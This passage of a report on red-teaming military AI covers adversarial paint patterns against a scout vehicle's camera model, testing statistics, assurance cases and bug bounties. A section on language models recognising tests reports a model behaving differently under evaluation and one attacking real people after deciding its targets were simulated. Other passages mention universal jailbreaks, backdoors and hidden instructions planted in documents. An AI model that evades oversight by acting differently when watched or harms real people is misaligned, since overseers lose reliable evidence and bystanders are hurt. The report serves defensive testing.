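Suppose the camera model misses one paint pattern in every 100, and misses that one every time. A red team that tries 60 random patterns has a 55% chance of not finding the flaw. The militia then captures a scout and shows its camera printed pictures of painted trucks, which it can do indoors in a night or two. After 299 patterns, the same number as in the table, the militia has a 95% chance of having found one the camera misses. It then paints that pattern on every truck, and the scout's failure rate goes from 1% to 100%.

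Random trials estimate the average failure rate across attacks, but a patient enemy looks for the attack with the highest failure rate. However many random trials testers run, they can't put a useful limit on that highest rate unless they have covered every attack.

A good red team also searches for the worst case, so its failure to find one is better evidence than a random sample would give. But it changes its methods after each failed attempt, so the formula, which assumes repeats of one experiment, doesn't apply to its attempts. The confidence limit is still worth reporting for a fixed attack, since the official can use it to judge how reliably the scout handles this paint on this road.

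The Department of Defense suggests another statistical method in its guidebook on autonomous systems. Testers count major failures, minor failures, wrong decisions and losses of control, then fit a curve to show how quickly the system is improving and when it might be good enough. The department cautions that most models of this kind don't account for changes in the environment, and an enemy who adapts is such a change. The curve can also fall because the red team has run out of ideas. It makes sense to plot the number of new attack types beside the failures, so that officials can see whether the red team was still trying new attacks.

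### Reporting the effort behind a result

Since a single failure rate can't describe an enemy who adapts, the red team should report how hard it tried. In this invented example, two teams both report that no attack succeeded:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 2 people for 3 days | 5 people for 20 days |
| Access | Could query the model | Had the parameters, the training data and a spare scout |
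| Attack types tried | Small changes to pixels | Paint, netting, decoys, jamming and altered models |
| Known attacks left out | Not stated | White paint in snow |
| Nearest to success | Not recorded | Netting delayed the report until the scout was 60 metres away |

Team A's result is almost useless to the official. Team B's 100 working days give some reason to think a militia would struggle too, and Team B's report shows what to try next.

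When an attack succeeds, the time to first success is a useful measure. Red teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways round a language model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way. A pass-or-fail test would have missed the improvement, but reporting only the 40-fold figure could mislead readers into thinking the protection lasts much longer than a few hours.

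The time to first success also depends on who is attacking. A team that broke the previous version may break the next one quickly by reusing its notes, and a team of beginners may make a weak system look strong. The report should describe the team's experience and tools. If the team never succeeds, the report should state, for example, "no success in 20 days" rather than give a time to first success.

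### Grading a finding and giving it an owner

The record of each successful attack should contain the model version, the team's access and actions, the number of attempts and how many succeeded, and the effect on the mission. The Department of Defense requires the test working group for an AI-enabled system to document unexpected behaviour and to record the issues it discovers so that they can inform later tests. A record is much more likely to lead to a repair if it also names one person responsible and sets a deadline.

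Testers can grade findings on the planners' scales for mission effect and likelihood, replacing some of the planners' guesses with measurements. For example, if a pattern designed on a substitute model hides the truck in eight runs out of ten, the planners' likelihood of 2 for painted vehicles should rise to at least 4, which raises the finding's score from 10 to at least 20.

Operators should judge the mission effect, and the red team should judge how easily an enemy could repeat the attack. The developer can dispute a grade but shouldn't be able to change it. For example, engineers may want to call the delayed "road clear" signal a minor fault because they can repair it in an afternoon. That is a good reason to repair it first, but the grade should still reflect the ambush it could lead to.

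US experience with ordinary cyber red teams suggests that the faults they find often go unfixed. A 2020 follow-up audit by the Department of Defense's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that the department's organisations had not consistently fixed the vulnerabilities that red teams had reported. They had also not consistently recorded the unfixed ones in a "plan of action and milestones", a list of outstanding weaknesses with the work and dates for dealing with each. An earlier audit had already identified some of these vulnerabilities.

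MeriTalk reports that the auditors' explanations included failures to assess how the vulnerabilities affected the mission and to set aside resources for repairs. Without knowing how a vulnerability affects the mission, a manager has little basis for moving money from a new feature to a repair. ExecutiveGov reports that the auditors recommended a risk-based process for judging findings, and a single organisation to read red team reports and look for weaknesses that recur across the department. That organisation might notice, for example, that five vehicles use the same public detector and share its blind spots, a pattern no single programme could see.

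Contractors need the same discipline. DoW OIG (2026), a review of lessons from 12 reports by the same office under its newer name, describes an agreement that contracting officers would check whether contractors fix their vulnerabilities and write plans for those they can't fix in time. These audits concern networks and computers, so they don't show how programmes handle a camera model that misses painted trucks. Programmes may handle such faults worse, since no software patch exists for them and the repair may need months of new pictures.

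### When a repair fails

Suppose the developers answer the finding about stripes by adding several hundred pictures of the red team's striped truck to the training data. The red team tests the old and new models on the same bench, with these invented results:

| What the camera sees | Old model reports a vehicle | New model reports a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The red team's stripes | 20% | 94% |
| Wider stripes that the developers have not seen | 22% | 41% |
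| Netting over the cab | 35% | 36% |
| Ordinary truck | 95% | 90% |
| Empty road | 2% | 8% |

The militia can still get past the new model more than half the time by using a wider brush, but a contractor who reported only the stripes could call the finding closed. The new model is also worse at its ordinary work. It misses twice as many normal trucks as the old one and reports a vehicle on about one empty road in 12, which would delay the platoon needlessly.

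The retest should therefore cover the original attack, variants the developers haven't seen, ordinary inputs and the faults that earlier repairs were meant to fix. The red team should also have time to attack the repair itself. For example, if the engineers add a rule that stops the scout whenever it sees a vivid pattern, the militia could delay every patrol by hanging a striped sheet from a tree.

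A short retest is weak evidence that a repair works. The 30-month plan sets aside five days for repeating successful attacks. If all eight runs each morning tested one repair and the attack failed in all 40, that pattern could still succeed in up to 7% of runs, and there would be no time left for controls, variants or the other repairs. Most variants will therefore have to go through the bench test, with a few outdoor runs to confirm the result.

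Good design can reduce the amount of retesting. The Department of Defense recommends code isolation, which keeps critical software separate so that changes to the rest need much lighter testing. This suits a change to the scout's maintenance menus, but it helps much less with the camera model, which is itself critical. Software that is isolated on the computer can also still affect the mission through the person using it. For example, a new map screen might draw the operator's eyes away from the video.

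Some repairs don't change the software. For example, the army could order operators to watch the whole video before the platoon moves. The red team needs to test that order too, using tired operators who have had no trouble all week.

### Accepting what remains

Some findings will remain unresolved at the fielding date, and someone has to decide whether the troops should use the system despite them. The Department of Defense calls for formal risk acceptance, in which officials document the risk they will tolerate and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. Officials should set these limits before the trials, because otherwise someone can always find a reason to accept a poor result. If the army decides in advance that the scout must report 90% of trucks under unfamiliar paint from at least 100 metres, a result of 70% is a failure.

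One named official with authority over the people at risk should sign the acceptance. A programme manager is a poor choice because a delay hurts the manager's schedule, while the infantry bear the danger. The official needs to see the red team's own account, including attempts that nearly worked, not only the manager's summary.

For the scout, the acceptance might state that the model still misses about three in ten trucks with unfamiliar paint, and that units may use the scout only while an operator watches the full video. It would expire after six months or with the next version of the model, whichever came first. An expiry date matters because the risk can grow after the official accepts it. If the militia captures a scout in the second month, the official should decide again.

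### The assurance case

An assurance case combines the programme's bench tests, field trials, cyber tests, repairs and accepted risks into a structured argument that a system is safe, secure and fit for its purpose. As the Department of Defense describes the method, the writers start with a claim about the whole system, divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and explain why the evidence is enough. They also list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and answer each with a counterargument or a remedy.

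The scout's main claim might be "On forest roads without snow, a platoon can rely on the 'road clear' signal when the enemy is a local militia." Three of the smaller claims could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Red team's result | Consequence for the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scout reports vehicles in time | Scores on the independent test set and field trials | Stripes hid a truck | Claim fails until a repair passes the retest |
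| Only approved models reach the scout | Signature check on every file | A workshop had switched the check off | Signature evidence no longer supports the claim |
| An old signal can't send the platoon forward | Signals expire after 30 seconds | No success in four days with full access | Adds support, with the effort stated |

A successful attack is a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim in the argument, while an unsuccessful attack supports the claim only as strongly as the effort behind it. The red team can also test the argument without attacking the scout, by asking what each claim assumes. The signature check worked as designed, but the claim was still false because it depended on a workshop's habits.

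Sometimes the writers answer a defeater by narrowing the main claim. The scout's claim includes "without snow" because nobody tested white trucks in winter. Narrowing the claim is honest as long as the troops' orders include the same restriction.

The department points out that assurance cases take a lot of work, become hard to manage for complex systems and give no easy way to calculate overall confidence. There is also a risk that the developer, who usually writes the case, will look for evidence that supports it. Having the red team write the defeaters helps protect against this and takes little extra effort. The department also recommends building the case alongside the system, so that testers notice missing evidence while they can still collect it. NASA's AdvoCATE software and AMLAS, a process for systems with learned components, can help with building the case.

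### Language models that recognise a test

All this evidence relies on the assumption that a system behaves in service as it did in the test. That is fair for the scout's camera model, which marks vehicles in a picture and has no information about why it was given the picture. A backdoored model is an exception, because an attacker could choose a trigger that never appears in tests. The assumption is less safe for the language-model agent at headquarters, which may detect signs in its instructions and documents that the situation is staged.

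In one UK AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model may consider this without acting on it. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audits, reviewers who examined the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In the same post, cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

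A test can make a model look worse than it does in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction. This suggests that, for the headquarters agent, hiding what a test measures matters more than hiding the fact that it is a test.

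Clean results are harder to interpret when a model may have recognised the test. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 by the testing company Apollo Research. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's output mentioned being tested so much that Apollo drew little evidence from the result.

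A model can also mistake reality for a test, which is more dangerous in a headquarters. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reproduced the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. A contractor might excuse such behaviour by saying the model knew it was only an exercise, so a red team should follow this advice.

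Monitoring after fielding is the natural safeguard against behaviour that tests miss. A common method uses one language model to review another's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties this method depends on are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A headquarters therefore can't justify thin testing by promising to monitor the agent closely later.

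The institute tested general-purpose commercial models of the kind military offices use through portals such as GenAI.mil. The warning applies to these models, but the 96% figure may not, because a military agent would have different instructions, tools and documents. The warning has little bearing on the scout's camera or a missile's image matcher. The manual on AI-enabled systems doesn't cover language-model agents, so each programme has to decide how to deal with test recognition.

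Military exercises are especially easy for the headquarters agent to recognise, because staff often mark the messages with the word "exercise" so that nobody mistakes them for real orders. A red team could instead replay a week of real message traffic on an isolated copy of the system, with one forged report added. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can tell evaluations from real deployment. The red team could measure how realistic its own test is by having the agent sort equal numbers of real and staged reports. If the agent does no better than chance, the staged reports are probably realistic enough. If it gets 90% right, the team should find out what gives the staged reports away before trusting the test results.

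### Signs of an empty exercise

An official who wasn't at the trials can still find out from the paperwork whether the red team had a real chance to break the system:

- **The developer set the scope.** The plan covers small changes to pixels, which the model handles well, and leaves out paint. The official should ask who removed attacks from the plan and why.
- **Nobody retested.** The record shows the date of each repair but no test after it.
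- **Findings have no owner.** "The programme will address this" names nobody whom the official could telephone in three months.
- **No result could have delayed fielding.** Officials set no limits beforehand, or had already announced the delivery date to the troops.
- **The versions don't match.** The digital fingerprint of the tested model differs from that of the model in the vehicles.
- **The red team left nothing untested.** Every team runs out of time or permission for something, so a report with no list of omissions probably hides some.

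## Sharing methods and people between defence and the cyber community

Red teams miss some attacks that people elsewhere already know about. A university researcher may know which patterns fool a certain type of detector, and an infantry sergeant knows where a militia would park its trucks, but the two have little reason to meet.

### What each group knows

Five groups have most of the knowledge that a red team needs to attack an AI-enabled system:

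| Group | Usually knows | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons testers | How to run safe, repeatable trials and judge the effect on a mission | How learned models fail |
| Certified cyber red teams | How to enter live military networks and stay unnoticed | What to do with a model file once they reach it |
| Machine-learning researchers | How to design attacks on models and measure them | Clearances, military data and experience of field trials |
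| AI companies | How they trained their models and how customers use them | Independence, and experience of units under attack |
| Independent hackers | Tricks that the designers didn't expect | Access to the system and knowledge of its mission |

The attack on the scout through its model supplier would need several of these groups. A machine-learning researcher would have to prepare the altered file, cyber testers could get it past the update server, and weapons testers would have to find out whether a platoon then drove into an ambush.

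Some officials say they lack part of this knowledge. An Army official said of the service's plan to defend its networks with AI agents, "We need help in implementing agents securely", according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*.

### Catalogues of attacks

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs a public catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. It lists attackers' aims, the techniques for each, and possible defences. MITRE built it with Microsoft and others from 2020, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, and every technique in it is based on published research or a documented incident.

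The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. EC-Council, a security training company, later counted 170 techniques, presumably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies.

Companies supply much of the new material in MITRE ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations for their part in a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Five of the 16 are banks, and the others include Microsoft, a hospital operator and the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. The project expanded ATLAS's coverage of language models and agents, and its first practice scenarios dealt with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. This work is more useful for testing the headquarters agent than the scout's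 camera. Banks have no reason to study painted trucks, and an army that studied them might classify the results.

ATLAS also grades each technique by the evidence for it. A technique that has worked in a research or academic setting counts as "feasible", and the next grade is "demonstrated". Planners could use the grades as a starting point for their likelihood scores, but a low grade may only mean that nobody has reported a real attack.

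Defence teams can also learn from incident reports. *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (CTID, 2024) describes a system for collecting them, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) set up with 15 companies and other organisations. An attack on one member can become a case study that a defence team reads for free. Defence teams probably contribute less, because their incidents are often secret.

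A catalogue also helps people use the same terms. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published a paper offering a common language for attacks on machine learning, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. US testers could benefit from a common language, since "extraction" has a different meaning in their manual than it does among security researchers.

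### Common tools and guidebooks

Testers can learn more from a tool than from a catalogue entry because they can run it. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox began as a way for academics to share code. DARPA then paid researchers to improve it under a programme called GARD. The programme also produced Armory, a testbed that repeats attacks on a defence under controlled conditions, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches. DARPA (2021) released all three to the public.

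The release included defences that Google Research knew were broken. A learner attacks one of these, works out why it looked stronger than it was, and then knows what to check in a real defence. Cyber testers might learn well this way, since many trained by breaking into practice networks.

IBM Research has since adapted the toolbox into HEART, a smaller set of attacks for defence testers. *Introduction to HEART* describes how it works with the Department of Defense's other AI test software and has a simple interface for people who write little code. HEART is part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme of the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes other tools that compare datasets or add realistic sensor effects to images.

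Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* says shared tools are needed because defence programmes had been building their own, with little assurance that these would work together. Kitware develops some of the replacements, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible. Two programmes can't compare robust accuracy if one's tool runs a single attack and the other's runs five.

Guidebooks carry knowledge mainly from defence to industry. The Department of Defense cleared its guidebook on autonomous systems for unlimited release and intended it to inform companies' testing as well as the government's. Before bidding for a contract, a small firm can therefore find out how testers will examine its vehicle. But no public guidebook could list the attacks that have worked on weapons in service.

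### Bug bounties and contests

Bug bounties bring in people a defence ministry would not employ. The US programme, Hack the Pentagon, has run since 2016. At first each bounty had a fixed period and scope, but CDAO's *Continuous Bounty* announced a year-long bounty that would begin with public-facing websites.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ethical hackers collaborate with Defence to strengthen cyber security* reports that 26 hackers took part in a first 30-day challenge. Computer Weekly's *MoD ethical hacking programme expands after initial success* reports that more than 100 hackers have attacked the ministry's systems since 2021, and that the ministry has extended the scheme to some key suppliers. This could be useful for AI, because an enemy might find it easier to tamper with training pictures at a labelling firm than inside a ministry.

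Singapore has published unusually full figures on its bug bounties. In 2019 its defence ministry invited attacks on 11 internet-facing systems, according to MINDEF's *Defence Networks and Systems Strengthened Through Second Bug Bounty Programme* (2019). The 305 participants sent in 52 reports. The ministry accepted 20 of them and paid US$16,000 in total, which is $800 per valid report or about $52 per participant. It learned of 20 flaws for less than the cost of a short consultancy contract, but it also had to check the 32 reports it did not accept. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2018) lists Russia among the participants' countries in the first round. A ministry can accept Russian participants when it tests a public website, which Russian hackers can reach anyway, but it could hardly accept them when it tests a weapon.

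The CDAO tried the same approach on language models in early 2024 with a month-long public bounty, starting with open-source chatbots. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), participants competed for shares of $24,000 by finding cases where a model treated legally protected groups unfairly. The bounty tested for an unintended fault rather than for resistance to an enemy, but it showed that the department could pay members of the public to attack an AI model.

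An army could run a contest on vehicle recognition without revealing its own model. It could train a stand-in model on civilian vehicles, built on the same public detector as the scout, and offer a prize for the paint pattern that hides a van from the greatest distance. The red team would then try the best entries on the real scout in private. Some would fail, because an attack that works on one model doesn't always work on another, but the red team would get an idea from outside the programme from each.

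### The crowdsourced pilot in military medicine

For its next exercise, the CDAO recruited clinicians and health analysts instead of hackers to test three language models on clinical notes and medical advice. The pilot took place in autumn 2024, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). The more than 200 participants were volunteers from that agency, the military's medical university and the armed services.

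DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025) reports that the cases were invented, so no real patient's data went into the models. The organisers hid the models' names to keep participants from favouring one they already liked.

Their 800 or more findings average about four per participant. Officials told DefenseScoop that some concerned demographic bias but gave little detail. They also declined to name the models, repeating that they had hidden the names to prevent bias during the evaluation. That was a good reason to hide the names from participants, but it doesn't explain why officials still withheld them afterwards. A military hospital that uses one of the three models can't tell from the published results whether it chose the worst-performing one.

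Officials promised a collection of benchmark datasets for testing future vendors, according to the official release reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. They also promised a playbook to help other parts of the department run similar exercises. The playbook doesn't seem to have become public by early December 2026, although the department may be using it internally.

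The office has also lost standing. In August 2025 it stopped reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. Some analysts argued that the change could mean less attention to AI. The work did not stop at once, since slides from that September by the pilot's leader, Johnson (2025), still listed red teaming of the most advanced AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department should make such testing routine, with a shared store of benchmarks and adversarial tests before deployment.

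The same method could work for the scout. Infantry soldiers could spend an afternoon marking the moments in its video when they would have stopped the platoon. They might notice that the model ignores a trailer without its truck, a case an AI specialist might not think to test.

### Contracts and recruitment in Britain

Britain has paid outsiders to attack AI since at least 2020. That year the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds inventions for the Ministry of Defence, began supporting Advai, a small company that looks for ways to make models fail. Advai then worked with the ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, to develop printed patterns that disrupt image recognition. Advai's chief executive says in DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better* that a drone "might read a van as a tree". He adds that Advai can design the patterns without inside knowledge of the model and make them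 look like existing patterns, so that people are less likely to notice them.

DASA gives no success rates, so outsiders can't compare these patterns with the Fraunhofer camouflage. The funding did build expertise that other organisations could use. Advai served as an examiner at Defence Cyber Marvel 2024, an Army Cyber Association competition, and so brought knowledge of AI attacks to cyber teams.

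The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced in 2024, links larger institutions. Plexal, which handles LASR's work with industry, says the partners include Dstl, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the NCSC, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. According to TechRound, the government put in £8.22 million and invited NATO allies to collaborate.

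People also move by changing jobs. UK AISI has hired specialists from leading companies and universities and works with Dstl and the NCSC. But recruitment tends to move knowledge one way. A researcher who joins a secret programme brings her knowledge with her but may never be able to publish what she learns there. A temporary exchange would return some of that knowledge. For example, a weapons tester who spent six months at a university could teach students how glare and dust ruin an experiment without mentioning any particular weapon.

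### Trials among allies

Allies can also attack each other's machines in joint trials. Australia, Britain and the United States held one such trial, called TORVICE, in South Australia from 4 September to 5 October 2023 under AUKUS, their defence technology partnership. According to Janes (2024), Britain brought two Viking uncrewed ground vehicles, and the United States brought a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with autonomy software that the US Army had developed.

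Australian scientists played the enemy by attacking robotic vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with navigation signals such as GPS while the vehicles carried out missions such as scouting a route. Some of the vehicles stood in for autonomous missile launchers, but none carried weapons, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024).

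This arrangement suits a red team because the attackers had no stake in the success of the American or British software. Neither that account nor Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* mentions camouflage, poisoned data or altered models, or reports how often the attacks worked. The three governments presumably exchanged those figures, but other allies and researchers can learn only that the trial took place.

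Janes reports that in an earlier trial, in Britain in April 2023, the three countries built recognition models together, changed them during missions to add new targets, and shared the data and the models. A US official says in GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous AI-enabled sensing systems* that the partners can now combine any of their datasets, models and vehicles. This saves work but also spreads weaknesses. If an enemy poisoned one country's training pictures, vehicles in three armies could miss the same marked truck, just as one bad update could affect every scout. The partners therefore need to share test results as freely as models.

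Some Australian commentators want more testing in Australia. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* proposes that the Australian Defence Force set up an independent review, including red teaming, of high-risk systems. The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) reports a wider criticism that the AUKUS partnership's technology agenda is too broad to deliver quick results, but finds that the partners have made progress.

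### Do the AI and cyber communities work apart?

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red teaming has neglected decades of experience in computer security. In their view, most teams look for flaws in one generative model and overlook the software, people and organisations around it. They also object that many AI companies build a model before asking people to attack it. They think red teams should question a project from its conception.

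They propose red teaming at two levels. Micro-level red teaming attacks the model, while macro-level red teaming follows the whole system through seven stages, from inception to retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all. For the scout, they might ask whether a soldier with a thermal camera could do the job. Weapons testers could easily forget the retirement stage. If the army scrapped an old scout with its model still inside, the militia could get the model without having to capture a scout.

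Defence practice partly supports the complaint about separate communities. None of the 26 types of test in the US cyber manual is specifically for learned models, and most published attacks on military image models involve only the image. But the Plymouth researchers planted their backdoor with malware, DARPA's SABER programme combines cyber attacks with attacks on models, and LASR brings GCHQ together with universities. These are all research projects, so the two communities seem better connected in research than in the rules that ordinary programmes follow.

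Majumdar and colleagues' criticism of timing applies less well to defence. Cyber table-top exercises can take place before any equipment exists, and US policy requires a plan for realistic testing before an autonomous weapon enters formal development. The XQ-58A fits their criticism better, because its analysts arrived after engineers had settled the design.

Commercial language models are a different case, because the department buys them finished. The medical pilot attacked finished models, but officials described both uses as prospective, so the pilot's findings could still affect which model a clinic bought, what it allowed the model to do, or whether it used one at all.

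Majumdar and colleagues trace red teaming to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which the red pieces stood for the enemy. They also say that the goal should be to work out together what could make a system fail, rather than to find ways to break it. That advice only partly suits weapons. A discussion can expose a bad assumption about the scout's radio, but somebody has to paint a truck and park it on the road to find out whether the camera sees it.

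The paper presents no original data and focuses on generative AI, so it can't show how often weapons programmes make these mistakes. It also acknowledges that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI systems, because their behaviour is probabilistic. A cyber tester who repeats a successful break-in usually gets the same result, but a pattern that hides a truck from an AI system may fail an hour later.

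### What gets in the way

**Classification** can keep people who have a problem from talking to people who could explain it. The Department of Defense lists the conflict between sharing and protecting data as a challenge for testers of autonomous systems. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, October 2026) reported on a department memo that blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction". The pilot may speed up the release of harmless findings. But an AI that helps decide what is secret would be a valuable target, so a red team should attack it first, for example with documents that contain hidden instructions.

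**Company secrets** have a similar effect. Vendors may withhold data as proprietary, and the Department of Defense adds that they may label and organise it in their own ways where no contract sets a standard. Even when a vendor shares its data, other organisations' software may therefore be unable to read it. A Senate bill proposed in October 2026 would direct the Secretary of Defense to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

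**Security clearances** take time and exclude many foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the AI field. A programme can avoid the problem for some work by giving outsiders a stand-in model. The final trials still require cleared people, because the red team has to know what the real system does.

Pay makes all this harder. An AI specialist can usually earn far more at a technology company than in government, and an $800 bounty for a valid report won't make up the difference. Some people will help out of curiosity or public spirit, but a programme can't plan its schedule around them. Advai's chief executive also points out that most of the leading AI research happens privately within companies. He was arguing for more public money for firms like his own, though few people in the field would disagree with him.

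### How much to publish

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, argued for openness by pointing to cryptography, which he said in DARPA's announcement had improved because outsiders could attack its methods. Developers of defences for AI often believe they have stopped a whole class of attacks, then find that a slight variation gets through. Such variations are found sooner when more people try to break the defence.

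The comparison has a limit. A good cipher stays secure even when everybody knows how it works, because its safety depends on a key that the owner can change in minutes. A camera model has no such key, so if somebody publishes a pattern that defeats it, the owner has to train a new model.

The case for secrecy therefore depends largely on how long repairs take. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and customers can then install the update overnight. One round of training, attack and diagnosis for the scout takes eight weeks, and the engineers then have to install the new model and test it in the vehicle. The militia needs only a morning and a tin of paint to exploit the flaw. For a missile already in storage, a repair could take years.

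Keeping a weakness secret gives less protection than it appears to if the enemy can find it unaided. Russian crews, for example, put tyres on their aircraft without the help of published research. Once an enemy is using a trick, keeping it secret mainly leaves other friendly programmes unprepared. A weakness that the enemy would struggle to discover, such as a hidden fault in one weapon's tracking software, deserves much stricter protection.

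Defence organisations already use several compromises. DARPA published GARD's general tools, while Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a related programme would focus more specifically on the military (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). DASA describes what Advai's patterns do without naming a system they defeat, and the Department of Defense plans to do the same in its shared library of past attacks.

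The scout's programme could write four versions of the same finding. Suppose wide stripes hide a truck from its camera:

| Reader | What the reader gets | What the programme holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The scout's engineers and independent testers | The full record | Nothing |
| Cleared staff on other programmes at home | The pattern, the public detector behind the model and the failure rate | The vehicle's name and where troops use it |
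| Allied test organisations | The type of pattern and a way to repeat the test on their own vehicles | The exact pattern and the failure rate |
| The public | A warning that broken outlines can hide vehicles from this kind of detector | Any working pattern and anything that identifies a system |

Removing the vehicle's name may not hide its identity. If the army has only one vehicle with a camera at knee height, readers can identify it from a warning about low cameras. Before the programme releases the public version, someone outside the programme should read it and try to guess the system.

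Majumdar and colleagues suggest a more organised method, which computer security already uses. Researchers who acted in good faith would have legal protection. Coordination centres would receive reports in a standard form and pass them to everyone subscribed to a relevant tag, such as the name of a model. If five vehicle programmes shared a public detector, all of them would hear about a new flaw at once. But an army that subscribed to that detector's tag would reveal that its vehicles use it. The army could instead subscribe to every tag and sort the reports itself, which would take more work but reveal much less.

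### Three groups with incomplete training

None of these channels helps much if nobody in the programme can understand what arrives. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes three groups of people who each lack part of the training:

- **Testers without experience of autonomy** know how to run a trial but may vary the wrong things. They might drive the scout past the same truck 60 times and believe they had tested its eyesight.
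- **Specialists in autonomy and AI without experience of defence testing** know the model but may misjudge what officials need. They might report an average accuracy when the official wants to know whether a platoon can trust the "road clear" signal at dawn.
- **People from other fields who have neither kind of experience** still make decisions that affect the tests. A contracting officer might give up the training data for a discount.

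The fourth problem in the guidebook is that organisations may not have arranged people's roles to suit the work. The guidebook warns that these gaps lead to longer and more expensive test programmes, missed faults and misunderstandings between specialists. They can also shift the risk to troops, who then discover the missed faults in combat.

The guidebook's remedies are surprisingly narrow. Its list of methods that can help with personnel includes continuous testing, assurance cases, substitute vehicles and tests of AI models, but not recruitment, courses or exchanges. The listed methods may help people learn from each other as they work, but somebody has to know how to use them first. The guidebook also doesn't cover organisational roles and responsibilities, so it can't help much with the fourth problem.

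Simple tools such as HEART's interface let more testers run attacks, which helps the first group, but they also make it easier to produce a number that the tester can't interpret. A tester who doesn't know why the limit on pixel changes matters could report 85.5% robust accuracy for the scout in good faith. A short course should therefore include a few results that look good but are wrong, such as those from Google's broken defences.

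The second group, AI specialists, needs experience of field trials. In a week at the scout's trials, a specialist will see how testing is affected by rain on the lens, a tired operator and a safety officer who stops an interesting run. The third group, made up of contracting officers, lawyers and commanders, is the largest and gets the least attention because people don't usually think of them as testers. They don't need to know how to attack a model, but half a day with the red team could show a contracting officer which attacks the team can't run without the training data, before the next vendor offers a lower price in exchange for keeping that data.

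## How far the testing is carried out

A contracting officer who understands the red team's needs may still give up access to the training data if nobody consults the testers in time. Failing to consult them seems to be common. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US government agencies for Congress, found that nearly half of the weapon programmes it examined had not asked testers for advice while writing the acquisition strategy, the plan for how to build and buy the system.

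The finding comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), one of four GAO audits published between December 2025 and October 2026. The audits are more useful for judging whether programmes have the time, staff and access that a red team needs than for counting how many systems red teams have attacked, which none of them set out to do. Programmes that lack these resources are unlikely to do thorough red teaming, though some secret programmes may do better than the public record suggests.

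### Testers who arrive late

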